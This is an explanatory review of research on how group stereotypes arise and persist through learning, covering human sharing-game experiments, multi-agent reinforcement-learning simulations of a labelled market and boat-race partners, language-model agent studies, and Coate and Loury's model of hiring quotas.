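| Outcomes seen | Still too low by, at a rate of 0.1 | Still too low by, at a rate of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

After ten swaps, her estimate averages 0.56 at the faster rate and 0.37 at the slower one. If the office then reopens, the fast learner will on average keep swapping, because 0.56 is more than the office's 0.5. The slow learner will go back to the office and stop learning about the ward, although she has seen the same promises kept. She would have needed about 35 swaps to reach 0.5. These rates are illustrative and do not come from the fitted models, but the number of outcomes is realistic, because a participant in the sharing game who divided choices evenly would have seen each player's result about 20 times.

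A low learning rate also hides differences within the group. Suppose the nurse starts with the same estimate for two surgical colleagues, one who keeps 70% of promises and one who keeps 30%. After 20 outcomes from each, her estimates differ by 0.35 on average at a learning rate of 0.1, close to the true difference of 0.4. At a rate of 0.02, they differ by only 0.13. So slow learning hurts the most reliable members of a disparaged group most, because the learner can hardly tell them from the rest.

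### Whether people merely applied a base rate

A base rate is how common something is in a group, and using one is often sensible. Someone who cannot remember how often a particular player shared might rely instead on what they have heard about the group. On this view, people in the experiments were using the information the researchers gave them, and there was nothing wrong with how they learned.

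Schultner and colleagues give three replies. First, the model in which people apply the stereotype without learning fitted the data worst. Second, participants favoured the praised group even when the instructions discredited the descriptions and participants were paid for accuracy. Third, participants claimed to have observed a difference in sharing.

The first reply answers only a crude version of the objection. A sensible person would start from the base rate and then update it, which is closer to the bookkeeping model. That model also performed worse, but only because it lacks separate learning rates, and a difference in learning rates need not be a mistake. If the nurse gave the warning as much weight as 49 earlier swaps, her learning rate for the first real outcome would be 1/50, or 0.02. People who found the bad description more convincing than the good one would therefore learn more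 slowly about the disparaged group at first.

The third reply is also open to doubt, because someone who fills a gap in memory with the group's reputation would report the same false difference. The second reply is the strongest. After the warning in Study 6, participants had no good reason to give the descriptions any weight, and in Study 7 they had passed a test on this point. They may still have applied a base rate, but that would go against their stated aim and have the same practical result for the disparaged group.

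Every participant read one flattering description and one damning one, and the model sets the two starting estimates equal and opposite. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the initial preference came from praise for one group and how much from distrust of the other. A third group with no description would have helped separate the two.

### How the preference passes to people who only watch

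The observers in Studies 5 and 8 never read the descriptions. They watched the training rounds of an earlier participant, the demonstrator, seeing whom that person picked and whether the chosen player shared. In their own test rounds, the observers also favoured the praised group, even in Study 8, where the demonstrators had been trying to ignore the stereotype.

Schultner and colleagues examined this kind of transmission in six studies with 1,550 observers. Their explanation is *value shaping*, in which a demonstrator's choice raises the observer's estimate of the person chosen, whatever happens next. Observers' choices fitted a rule with two learning rates, α for rewards and κ for choices:

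new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate) + κ × (choice − old estimate)

"Choice" equals 1 when the demonstrator picks that player. Rewards had about twice as much influence as choices, so suppose α is 0.2, κ is 0.1 and the observer's estimate starts at 0.5. If the player shares, the estimate rises to 0.65, compared with 0.60 from the reward alone. If the player does not share, it falls to 0.45 instead of 0.40. Being picked adds 0.05 in both cases, and members of a favoured group are picked more often. The rule fitted somewhat better when it credited the choice to the player's whole group rather than only to the individual.

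Observers misjudged where their preference came from. In the first of the six studies, they did not notice that demonstrators favoured one group, but they reported that its members had shared more often, by about 3.5 percentage points, although the results they had watched did not differ by group. An observer who attributes the preference to the players' behaviour has no obvious reason to correct it.

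Observers normally see results only for the players the demonstrator picks, but this biased sampling was not necessary for the group effect. In the fourth study, some of the 339 observers saw what both players would have done in every round. The group effect was 0.86 for them and 0.67 for those who saw only the chosen player's result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing feedback could still matter more in other settings, because these demonstrators split their choices 53 to 47 between the groups, so observers saw plenty of results from both. Value shaping may also have affected the people in Toma City who watched someone else's choices with shuffled results.

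The fifth study replaced some of the human demonstrators with a computer. Observers in this condition read that the computer's selections were random, so they had good reason to ignore them. They acquired the preference anyway, with an effect of 1.77, compared with 1.12 for observers who believed they were watching a person (p = 0.067 for the difference). The researchers suggest that observers may have treated the computer as if it had reasons, or that people come to value whatever they look at most. The result is relevant to people who copy biased advice from AI systems, although this computer gave no advice. In the sixth study, however, observers' preferences followed the demonstrator's more closely when they thought the demonstrator had scored well on a reasoning test (a correlation of 0.51) than when they thought the score was poor (0.30).

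Schultner and colleagues suggest that observers could pass the preference on to others in a self-perpetuating pattern, but some of it seems to be lost at each step. In the first three studies, demonstrators picked the favoured group 53.8, 55 and 63.4% of the time, and their observers did so about 53, 53 and 61% of the time. Measured from an even split, the observers' preference was roughly three fifths to four fifths as strong as the demonstrators'. At that rate, a preference would become small after being passed on several times, unless people along the chain also heard the stereotype itself. Neither paper followed a preference beyond the first observer.

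### Real groups and arbitrary colours

Descriptions of "Group A" and "Group B" make an experiment easier to control, but they don't reproduce a lifetime of hearing about race. Traast, Schultner and colleagues (2024), in *Race Effects on Impression Formation in Social Interaction*, used a similar sharing game with Black and White players and gave no descriptions. In two experiments with 239 and 179 White Americans, participants came to prefer White players, although Black and White players gave the same rewards. The preference was stronger among people with high explicit prejudice and among those with little personal motivation to avoid prejudice. The best model again had a separate prior and learning rate for each group. Participants did not report that White players had shared more often, whereas the people who had read about Groups A and B did report a false difference. The American experiments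 are therefore a clearer example of prejudice without a matching stereotype about sharing.

Traast, Doosje and Amodio (2025), in *Impression formation through social interaction*, used the same method in three experiments in the Netherlands, each with 66 to 83 White Dutch participants who played with White and Moroccan partners. Surprisingly, participants preferred Moroccan partners in all three experiments, although they held negative attitudes towards Moroccans on both direct and indirect measures. The model with group-specific priors and learning rates also fitted these data. It can evidently describe a preference in either direction, so a good fit is not evidence that a hostile stereotype becomes a hostile preference. Researchers also can't assume that the prior someone brings to a game matches the attitude they express on a questionnaire.

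People can also come to prefer one group without a description of either group or any history with them. Nafcha and Hertz (2024), in *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias*, had 680 people play a game in which five players collect stars on a grid. Instead of moving, a player can "zap" another, which puts them out of play for three turns. In the group conditions, participants first chose a team colour, which gave them two teammates (their in-group) and two opponents of the other colour (the out-group). The other four players were in fact programs. Programs called "zappers" attacked when someone stood between them and a star, and those called "avoiders" never attacked. The two teams' programs did not differ in behaviour. Participants zapped the out-group more than the in-group, even when all four programs were avoiders.

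Nafcha and Hertz attribute the persistence of this bias to three differences in how participants treated the out-group: a higher prior tendency to zap its members, faster learning from its attacks, and less readiness to expect peaceful behaviour from one member after seeing it in another. Only the difference in prior tendency has firm support, with an estimate of 0.75 and a credible range from 0.55 to 0.96. The estimated rates of learning from attacks were 0.84 for the out-group and 0.71 for the in-group, but the range for the difference ran from −0.27 to 0.60, and the range for the third difference also included zero. These estimates came from the 132 people in one condition, and a model in which participants learned nothing about one group member from another fitted almost as well.

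The prior in this model also differs from the one in the sharing game because it is a readiness to attack, and the model cannot distinguish expecting an attack from being willing to make one. Participants rated their teammates as more selfish than the out-group, which suggests that they did not hold a uniformly worse opinion of the out-group. Much of what the game measured may therefore have been prejudice that was present from the first turn and did not need a false belief to start it.

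### Guesses that nobody checks

Under the update rule, the nurse's estimate of the surgical ward doesn't change while she avoids the ward. Cox, Xie and Devine (2022), in *Untested assumptions perpetuate stereotyping*, argue that real people differ from the rule because making a stereotypic guess strengthens the association behind it, even if the person never learns whether the guess was right. Barncard (2022), in *Stereotypes can be self-reinforcing, stubborn even without any supporting evidence*, quotes Cox comparing this with a child rehearsing multiplication tables.

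Cox, Xie and Devine asked students to judge from social media profiles whether men were gay or straight. The researchers had invented the profiles, giving some men an interest in shopping and others an interest in sport. Students judged 20 profiles in a training block and 10 more in a test block. During training, one group received feedback that mostly confirmed the stereotypes, a second received feedback that mostly contradicted them, and a third received none. No group received feedback during the test block.

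Students in the first experiment followed the stereotypes in 64% of their training judgements. Students who received no feedback followed them more often in the test block, by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment (469 students) and 0.18 in the second (682 students). The increases were 0.53 and 0.52 for students who received confirming feedback. The rate did not reliably change for students whose feedback mostly contradicted the stereotypes.

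The researchers conclude that confirming evidence carries more weight than contradicting evidence. In their model, a guess adds 1 to an association, confirmation adds another 2 and contradiction subtracts 2, for totals of +3 and −1. (The numbers only illustrate the order of the effects.) But the scores of students who got no feedback are a better baseline than the students' own earlier scores, because they show how judgements drift without evidence. That drift was upward, so contradicting feedback had to offset it. Measured against this baseline, contradicting feedback changed the final rate more than confirming feedback did in both experiments.

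The cause of the drift is less certain. A reviewer of the paper suggested that students may have settled on the stereotype as an easy rule for a tedious task. A third experiment, with 289 students, gives some evidence against this. It mixed trials with and without feedback and later asked students what feedback each profile had received. Students wrongly remembered receiving feedback on about a third of the trials without it. Among students who made such errors, an average of 69% of the false memories confirmed the student's own earlier guess, while 61% confirmed the stereotype. If students had just been stereotyping again during the memory test, their earlier guesses should have made no extra difference.

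This could harden the nurse's opinion of the ward while she avoids it. Each time she thinks "he would have let me down" and goes to the office, she may later count the thought as an experience. The measured drift is small and comes from sessions of 30 judgements, so nobody knows whether it continues over months or soon levels off.

### Paying people to approach the other group

One remedy for avoidance is to pay people to make contact. Bischofberger, Saulin and colleagues tested this in *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias* (2025). German participants moved a small figure along a line, towards or away from a symbol representing a German or a Chinese person. Approaching the Chinese symbol earned five cents 80% of the time and cost five cents otherwise. The chances were reversed for the German symbol.

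The 47 people in this condition started out closer to the German symbol, but over 120 rounds they moved increasingly towards the Chinese one and away from the German one. The initial preference did not change in a comparison group of 50 people who received random rewards. The payments therefore changed behaviour, but hardly affected impressions. On a seven-point scale, the average rating rose from 3.7 to 3.8 for Chinese people and fell from 4.2 to 4.1 for Germans. The statistical analysis favoured no change over a change by about four to one, which is moderate evidence from a small sample.

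Learning in this experiment also looked different from learning in the sharing game. The best model had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, 0.38 and 0.01, and a model with separate rates for the two groups did worse. Bischofberger and colleagues suggest this is likely because the rewards came from a different source. In the sharing game, points came from the players, so each result was evidence about a member of the group. Here the money came from the experimenter, so a participant who approached the Chinese symbol learned only that approaching it paid, and could keep the same opinion of Chinese people without ignoring any evidence.

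The diversity bonus in Toma City also changed behaviour more than belief, although participants there did see how the people they hired performed. Bischofberger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhou and others in which the good outcomes came from people rather than a payment scheme. In-group and out-group members spared participants pain in 75% of trials, and participants' impressions of the two groups were closer afterwards.

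## Simulated agents that judge partners by a visible label

In Toma City and the sharing game, a program fixed how the members of each group behaved, so a participant's false belief could not change their behavior. Outside the laboratory, the people being judged learn too. A worker who keeps getting offers for one kind of job may get used to it and stop applying for others. Simulations let researchers follow both those who judge and those who are judged over many rounds. Because the researchers set each agent's abilities, they also know whether a belief about those abilities is true.

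Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025) built such a simulation in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*. They used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many agents learn at the same time and adapt to each other. Some agents specialise in chopping wood, some in mining stone and others in building houses, but the results below concern the choppers and miners. Choppers succeed at chopping 75% of the time and at mining 25% of the time, and miners have the reverse rates. To earn a point, an agent has to sell two units of wood or two of stone to a "market". The market sees a 16-digit code that identifies the agent and guesses which good it is selling. The sale goes through only if the guess is right. The market gains a point for a completed sale and loses one for a wrong guess.

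The market and every agent are separate neural networks that start with random settings and learn only from their own rewards. An agent's network receives information about the agent's wood, stone and coins, but not about the agent's code. It therefore cannot learn anything about the agent's group, only which actions earn rewards.

### Learning the label before the individual

In the first study, the codes were unrelated to skill, so the market had to learn about each agent separately. With 300 agents, its guesses eventually matched the agents' skills 95% of the time, although learning took longer with larger populations. This rules out the explanation that the network was too simple to tell so many individuals apart.

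In the second study, three of the 16 digits became a group label. In one group, half the agents were choppers, a quarter were miners and a quarter were builders. In another, the ratio of choppers to miners was reversed. The remaining digits still identified each agent, so the market could in principle have reached the same accuracy as before.

The market learned the label first because each sale gave it information about everyone with the same label, not just one individual, so it needed far fewer sales to learn what a group usually sells than what each member sells. By the time it might have learned about individuals, many of the miners in the chopper group had begun to bring wood. Agents with their group's less common skill (the "minority" agents) gathered the good they were skilled at about 21 percentage points less often than agents in the first study, and offered it for sale 11 points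 less often. Majority agents did both slightly more often.

With 30 agents, the market still guessed most minority agents' goods according to their real skill, but with 600 it almost always guessed according to the label. In a larger population, the market takes longer to learn about each individual but can learn the label as easily as before, so it learns the label further ahead of individual skill.

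### How a wrong guess changes what an agent does

Psychologists call this process *behavioural confirmation*. Someone acts on an expectation about another person, who responds by behaving as expected. Self-fulfilling beliefs usually come true this way.

Simple arithmetic shows why a miner would take up work it is bad at. A miner needs on average 2.7 turns to collect two units of stone and 8 turns to collect two units of wood. Each attempt to sell takes another turn. If the miner keeps its goods after a failed sale and tries again, and we ignore the other actions open to it, the average time it needs to earn a point depends on how often the market guesses "stone".

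| Market guesses "stone" | Turns per point from stone | Turns per point from wood |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 3.7 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| 15% | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 22.7 | 9.1 |

Once the market guesses stone less than about 15% of the time, the miner does better with wood, even though three out of four of its attempts at chopping fail. A miner that has switched earns a point roughly every 9 turns, compared with every 3.7 turns when the market correctly identifies its skill. It could recover the difference if the market learned its individual code, but it would first have to keep bringing stone despite repeated failed sales. Until then, at a 5% chance of a correct guess, each point would take almost 23 turns. The agents also value a point ten turns away at only about a third of a point now, which makes a long run of failed sales even less attractive.

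The market has less and less reason to change its guess. If everyone sold according to skill, guessing "wood" for the whole chopper group would be right for two thirds of the sales by choppers and miners. Once the miners bring wood half the time, the same guess is right for five sixths. The market's data now show a bigger difference between the groups than their skills do, which strengthens the guess that produced it. Occasional exploration would not help much, because a market that tried guessing "stone" for a miner who now sells wood would lose a point.

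Gelpí and colleagues found that minority agents earned 3.62 points less on average than agents in the first study, while majority agents earned 1.36 more. Total reward fell only slightly, so the total alone would not have shown how much the minority agents lost.

An experiment with people showed the same process four decades earlier. Skrypnek and Snyder (1982), in *On the self-perpetuating nature of stereotypes about women and men*, had pairs of strangers, a man and a woman, negotiate who would do which of a series of tasks. The pairs did not meet face to face, and the experimenters controlled whether the man believed that his partner was a man or a woman. The women ended up with more masculine tasks when their partners believed they were men than when their partners believed they were women. At first the women were responding to the men's proposals, but later they began to choose tasks that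 fit the men's beliefs on their own initiative. Because the men's partners were all women, a real difference between the sexes cannot explain the result. The experiment covered only one negotiation, so it cannot show how long the changed behaviour would last.

### A stereotype that outlives the difference behind it

In the second study, the market's belief had a true basis, because choppers were more common in one group. Gelpí and colleagues removed that basis in the third study by replacing the agents, a fifth at a time, with new ones whose skills were unrelated to their labels. After five replacements, each group had as many choppers as miners. The researchers then replaced the market too, with an untrained network.

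The stereotype grew stronger as the real difference disappeared. A new miner with the chopper label faced a market that already guessed "wood", so it learned to bring wood. By the end, agents whose skill did not match their group's reputation mostly gathered the good they were bad at, and sold the two goods about equally often. For agents it had never met, the market guessed the stereotypical good more often than their skills justified. The new market learned from agents who had already adapted to the old one, and it developed the same expectations.

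Its guesses matched what the agents sold, but no longer reflected what they were good at. More data from the same conditions would not reveal the mistake, as with the surgical staff who broke promises to a nurse who treated them badly. The researchers could see the mistake only because they had assigned the skills themselves.

Agents as a whole were now clearly worse off than in the second study, probably because more of them had the "wrong" skill. Originally, one in three of a group's choppers and miners differed from the majority. After the replacements, half of them did not fit the group's reputation, so the convention suited no more of them than the opposite one would have.

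The order of the replacements limits this result. The old market trained the new agents, and those agents then trained the new market, so there was always someone left to pass on the convention. If everyone had been replaced at once, the convention would presumably have disappeared, because nothing in the skills would have restarted it. The study shows that a stereotype can survive the replacement of a whole population when the generations overlap, as human generations do.

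### People in the roles of agent and market

In a fourth study, Gelpí and colleagues recruited 447 people online and analysed data from 423. About half played an agent with the less common skill in its group. Participants had 200 turns and the same 75% and 25% chances of success as the artificial agents. When the market mostly guessed against their skill, they adapted much as the artificial agents had. Their odds of bringing the good they were skilled at were about one eleventh of those for participants whose skill the market expected, and the gap widened over the game.

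The other participants played the market, where they saw a series of coloured aliens, each with its own nametag, and guessed whether each had brought wood or stone. The odds that a guess matched the alien's skill were about seven times as high for majority aliens as for minority ones. Afterwards, participants estimated how many members of each group were better at each task. Those who saw the population after all the agents had been replaced took the goods that aliens sold as evidence of their skill, and overestimated how common the supposed group skill was by 19 percentage points.

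Participants' attitudes to inequality made little difference. People who scored high on justifying the existing social system, or on preferring some groups to dominate others, did not stereotype noticeably more. Those who cared more about social justice distinguished less between majority and minority aliens, but only because they made more mistakes about the majority and were no better at judging the minority. Of the participants in the market role, 41% thought the aliens' world was fair and 13% thought it was somewhat unfair.

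These results support each half of the loop separately, but the experiment did not run the full loop. Participants played against recorded behaviour from one run of the simulation, so the market's guesses did not respond to what a participant sold, and the aliens did not adapt to a participant's guesses. People in the market role also had only 150 turns to learn about a population of 300. They could not have got to know most aliens individually, so relying on colour was sensible. The experiment shows that people mistake adapted behaviour for ability, but it cannot show whether they would still rely on colour if they met the same individuals often enough to know better.

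### Rowing partners with a colour and a badge

An earlier simulation, described by Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, gave agents more opportunity to judge partners as individuals. Six players started on a river bank, and each had to find a partner to row across with and collect apples. A player could paddle, which was fast if both did it but carried a penalty if the partner did not, or flail, which was slow but safe. Every player was purple or teal and wore a small badge that identified it throughout an episode of two or eight races.

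The researchers first worked out what different strategies would earn in a simplified version of the game. Two cooperators earn R = 3 each, and a cooperator whose partner does not cooperate earns S = 0. Let ρ be the chance that a partner chosen by colour cooperates, and k the number of rounds.

| Strategy | Total payoff | k = 8, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by colour, always cooperate and never leave a partner | k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S) | 12 |
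| Choose by colour, but leave a partner who does not cooperate | kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ)(R − S) | 21.0 |
| Choose the first partner by colour, watch everyone, and then choose only known cooperators | (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S | 22.5 |
| Know from the start who cooperates | kR | 24 |

The second formula subtracts three points from a perfect score of 24 for each bad partner the player meets. When half the partners cooperate, a player who leaves bad partners meets about one on average before finding a good one. Most of the gain therefore comes from remembering how one's own partner behaved, and watching the other boats adds only 1.5 points more.

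The formulas also show why a learner might never learn to use badges: when colour predicts cooperation well, a better guide adds little reward. If 90% of partners of the favoured colour cooperate, the four strategies earn 21.6, 23.7, 23.7 and 24. Looking beyond colour then adds about 2 points over eight rounds, compared with about 10 when colour reveals nothing.

In the full simulation, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained each learner among 20 players with fixed behaviour. Half of these players were purple and half cooperated, and the researchers varied how strongly colour was correlated with cooperation. They then stopped the learner's training and tested it in a new community where colour and cooperation were unrelated. Their index of discrimination is positive if a learner chooses partners more by colour than by behaviour. A learner that chooses at random scores between −10 and 10, one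 that chooses only by colour scores between 28 and 48, and one that chooses only by behaviour scores between −48 and −28.

They compared two learning algorithms, each with and without a memory module that could carry information from one race to the next.

| Memory module | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
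| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

A learner trained in a biased community can reasonably choose by colour in the first race, because it has no other information. By the eighth race, a good learner should have a strongly negative score. Memory lowered the scores, but only slightly. Even the more advanced of the two algorithms, with memory and eight races, could not reliably ignore colour.

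Bias in the training community had a larger effect. Learners from unbiased communities chose slightly more by behaviour than by colour in the last race, while all those from highly biased communities chose by colour. Between these extremes, discrimination rose roughly in proportion to the bias. The proportional rise surprised the researchers, since a learner that maximises reward should fully exploit even a weak correlation. They suggest that learners hedged because each episode drew only five partners from the community, so a colour that was better on average was often no better among those five.

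Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, tested a remedy in the boat race. During and after each race, learners saw a crown on any player who had paddled at least 75% of the time. If the crown stayed visible until players chose their next partners, learners chose mainly by behaviour in the last race, except when colour and cooperation had been perfectly correlated in training. The crown helped less if it faded earlier and learners had to remember who had worn it. Learners who discriminated less also earned more reward. The crowns were always accurate, but a real rating system that reflected its raters' prejudices could make discrimination worse.

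The 2025 paper gives two reasons why learners failed without crowns. First, reading other players' rowing and remembering their badges is difficult. Second, a learner that has come to prefer purple partners gets most of its experience with them, and its occasional experiments with teal partners go badly on average. This resembles the nurse's avoidance of the surgical ward, but the learner's belief about colour was true during training. The learner failed to discover that individual behaviour was a better guide.

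The belief became false only in the test community, where the researchers had switched off the learning updates that might have corrected it. Their results show that a learner carries a preference into a new setting, but not how long the preference would last if learning continued. The other players' behaviour was fixed, so the learner's preference could not become self-fulfilling.

### Group bias when colour predicts nothing

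Both simulations began with a real correlation between a label and something that mattered. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) tested whether group bias can arise without one. Eight red and eight blue agents collected resources and earned rewards by meeting agents with similar collections. Colour had no effect on the rewards. The researchers varied only how often agents met the other colour. Each agent played part of the time among its own colour and the rest in groups that ranged from all one colour to evenly mixed.

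The agents came to prefer partners of their own colour. In a separate test, where each agent could approach either a red or a blue partner, this preference was strongest among agents that had never met the other colour. It declined over time among agents that had any contact with the other colour, but stayed very high when a transparent barrier let the two groups watch each other without interacting. When the layout made most possible encounters cross-colour, agents with any access to the other group showed no bias.

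Less contact also made it harder to tell individuals apart. In another version, one agent in each group was a worse partner because meeting it froze both players for longer. When this freeze was moderately long, agents learned to avoid the bad partner in their own group but not the one in the other group. Across 13 runs, those with a larger gap between own-group and other-group recognition also tended to have a larger overall bias (a correlation of 0.63). Agents that cannot identify the one bad partner in a group have some reason to avoid the whole group.

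This is the best evidence from these simulations that group bias can arise without a true difference between the groups. But the researchers built in unequal contact, and the bias faded because agents could not avoid each other permanently. An agent that could always stay with its own colour might never have had the encounters that corrected its bias. Köster and colleagues also found that agents trained with equal contact had more encounters within their own colour when they later joined a biased population, because the other agents' choices limited theirs.

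Arbitrary labels do not always become important. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* reports a simpler reinforcement-learning model in which agents can use meaningless markers to coordinate. They do so only if the reward they regard as satisfactory is neither too low nor too high. When one way of coordinating brings a higher reward than another, the markers become irrelevant. In Gelpí and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the label starts out informative, so agents in the market have a reason to use it before any convention exists.

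### Agents that start with a prejudice

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some agents are prejudiced from the start. The 100 agents exchange opinions, and each estimates how much it trusts every other agent. Agreement increases trust, and an agent that distrusts a speaker moves away from the speaker's opinion. Every agent has a label, A or B, that is unrelated to the issues. The prejudiced agents perceive more agreement with their own group, and less with the other, than there really is.

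Without this bias, the population still splits into two hostile camps, but they are unrelated to the labels. If the bias is strong and common enough, the camps divide along the labels and the two labelled groups come to hold different opinions. The rule for updating opinions suggests that this happens because an agent that wrongly perceives disagreement loses trust in the speaker and then adopts opposing views, making the disagreement real. With an even stronger bias, trust depends on the labels whatever the agents' opinions are. The model explains how a prejudice can organise a society, but not how the prejudice arises.

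Caticha and colleagues also checked their learning rule against a language model. The model's opinions changed in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust changed in the predicted direction in 86% of 712. The tests covered only one model's responses to short invented histories, and the researchers did not run a population of language models to see whether the same camps would form.

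*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2025) describes an experiment in which language-model agents with names such as "person 1" performed jobs at which everyone succeeded 80% of the time. Within a single run, agents came to associate particular individuals with particular jobs, and more strongly when an AI "boss" assigned the work. These associations averaged out across runs. Since the agents had no groups to stereotype, the associations were individual reputations that arose partly by luck. When the agents had human names, ages and appearances, familiar social stereotypes appeared instead.

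*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) likewise found that groups of language models mostly reproduced common stereotypes. Bias spread mainly in the first round of conversation, perhaps because several agents already shared it. Language models learn from human writing, so their stereotypes are weak evidence about what interaction alone can create. The blank networks in the wood-and-stone market are better suited to that question.

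In evolutionary models, people copy successful strategies instead of learning individually. Stewart and Raihani (2022), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, modelled people who decide whether to help a stranger based on how many members of the stranger's group helped them before. One unhelpful member then reduces the help that everyone in the group receives, which affects more people in a large group. If the recipient gains 20 times what the helper loses, people stay more likely than not to help members of groups of up to about 50. If the recipient gains only five times as much, the limit is about 10. People often became too pessimistic about a group even when they usually helped its members, and stereotyping spread when remembering individuals took more effort.

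In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) modelled people who help those with good reputations. They found, however, that judging people by their group's reputation could produce either more or less cooperation than judging them by their own.

### What the built-in correlation leaves open

Gelpí and colleagues' simulation explains how a belief that is roughly true of a group can become exaggerated and then persist after it stops being true, but not how a belief with no basis begins. Such a belief might begin as in Toma City, where chance gave people different impressions of identical groups, or as in the sharing game, where a few sentences of description did the same. A market that started with either kind of error might set off the same loop, but only if its early guesses were wrong often enough, and for long enough, to change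 what agents bring. By the arithmetic above, a miner still does better to keep mining when the market guesses "stone" 20% of the time, and its sales would gradually correct the market's guesses.

The simulated society also has only one market, which Gelpí and colleagues intend to represent beliefs that a whole society shares. This makes the pressure on minority agents as strong as possible. A human miner might find another buyer or say what was in the cart. The researchers acknowledge that agents could solve the coordination problem by announcing their intentions, but they want to represent encounters between strangers who know little beyond each other's social category. The result therefore applies best where one expectation is widespread and people have little chance to show what they can do before others decide how to treat them.

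None of these simulations can show how much human prejudice arises in this way. The very small p-values reported for the artificial agents reflect thousands of simulated observations and don't measure the size of the effect in a real society. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that statistical discrimination is almost certainly part of discrimination in society, but that the size of its contribution is unknown.

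The simulations identify three conditions to look for together in deployed systems: the system can use a group label or a close substitute for one, it learns about groups faster than about individuals, and the people it judges change their behaviour in response. If the system then learns from that behaviour, accurate predictions are weak evidence that it has learned anyone's abilities. In the wood-and-stone market, predictions of sales improved partly because the market made the agents more predictable. An auditor could not detect this from the sales records alone and would need a separate test of skill, such as letting agents gather both goods and sell them without having to match a guess.

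## Employers who learn only from the people they hire

In the wood-and-stone market, some miners took up chopping because the market expected wood from anyone with their label. Coate and Loury (1993) had already modeled a similar effect between employers and workers in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*. In their model, employers can see a worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has the skill for a demanding job. Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer, and training costs some of them more than others. The two groups do not differ in ability or training costs.

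### Two beliefs that both hold up

A simplified version of their model, with made-up numbers, shows how this works. In it, trained workers pass the test 80% of the time and untrained workers 30%. The employer gains 1 from hiring a trained worker and loses 1 from hiring an untrained one. The job is worth 1 to the worker, and training costs are spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1.

If employers believe that half of a group is trained, they expect 40 trained and 15 untrained people to pass out of every 100 applicants. Someone who passes is then 73% likely to be trained, and someone who fails only 22% likely, so employers hire only those who pass. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 30% to 80%, a gain of 0.5. Half the group can train for less than 0.5 and does so, which matches what employers believed.

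Now suppose employers believe that only 20% of the group are trained. Of every 100 people, they expect 16 trained and 24 untrained people to pass the test, so even someone who passes is probably untrained. Employers therefore hire nobody from the group, which means training brings no reward and nobody trains. Only 30% then pass, rather than the 40% employers expected, and their opinion of the group gets worse. The outcome depends on whether their initial belief is above or below 3/11, or about 27%. If they start out believing that 30% are trained, half the group ends up training, but if they start at 25%, nobody does.

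Employers can therefore treat two identical groups differently and be right about both. They would be mistaken only if they attributed the difference to the groups' nature. Coate and Loury call these beliefs "self-confirming", but they are self-fulfilling, like the belief of the nurse and her curt friends, because workers adapt to them. Employers lose an average profit of 0.25 per applicant, and workers miss out on jobs that many of them would have trained for. A single employer cannot fix this by giving the group a chance, because workers train according to what they expect from employers in general, so it would hire untrained people.

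### When a hiring quota removes the stereotype

Coate and Loury then asked what happens if the government makes employers fill the better jobs from both groups at the same rate. In the example, employers hire 55% of the favoured group. If the other group is a small minority, it costs employers less to hire more of its members than to turn away good workers from the majority. At first nobody in the minority is trained. To reach 55%, employers have to hire the 30% who pass and about 36% of those who fail.

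An untrained minority worker now has a 55% chance of a job and a trained one has an 87% chance. Training is worth 0.32, so 32% of the group trains. Employers then need to hire fewer of the people who fail, which makes training more valuable. The trained share rises to 42%, then 46%, then 48%, and approaches 50%. By then employers would hire equally from both groups without the quota, so the government could drop it.

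If the group makes up more than about 31% of workers, employers lose more by hiring its untrained members than they earn from the majority. Their best way to comply with the quota would then be to hire nobody from either group, and the majority would stop training too. Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that a quota can leave both groups worse off in this way, by lowering employers' opinion of the favoured group.

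A quota can also preserve the stereotype. Coate and Loury show this with an example in which trained workers pass a test 70% of the time and untrained workers fail it 80% of the time. All other results are unclear. The job is worth 0.7 to the worker, and a bad hire costs the employer one and a half times what a good hire gains. Employers can then settle into hiring majority workers with unclear results but rejecting minority workers with the same results. In that case, 56% of the majority and 49% of the minority train.

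If a quota is added and the minority is 5% of workers, employers have to accept all the unclear results and some clear failures to hire minority workers at the majority's rate. That makes training less useful, since an untrained worker may get the job anyway. Fewer minority workers train, so employers have to accept more failures. This cycle continues until only 44% are trained and employers hire about one in five of those who clearly failed. The two groups then get good jobs at the same rate, but employers correctly believe that fewer minority workers are trained than before. Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. The quota would have to be permanent, because without it employers would go back to rejecting unclear results.

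The outcomes differ because training can be worth more in the second example. In the first, its value never exceeds 0.5, which is what training costs the average worker. In the second, it can reach 0.56. Coate and Loury's rough rule is that a quota will remove the stereotype if the test reveals little, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when its value is highest. If neither is true, the stereotype may survive. They also prove that patronizing outcomes can occur without the special features of their example, provided the minority is small enough.

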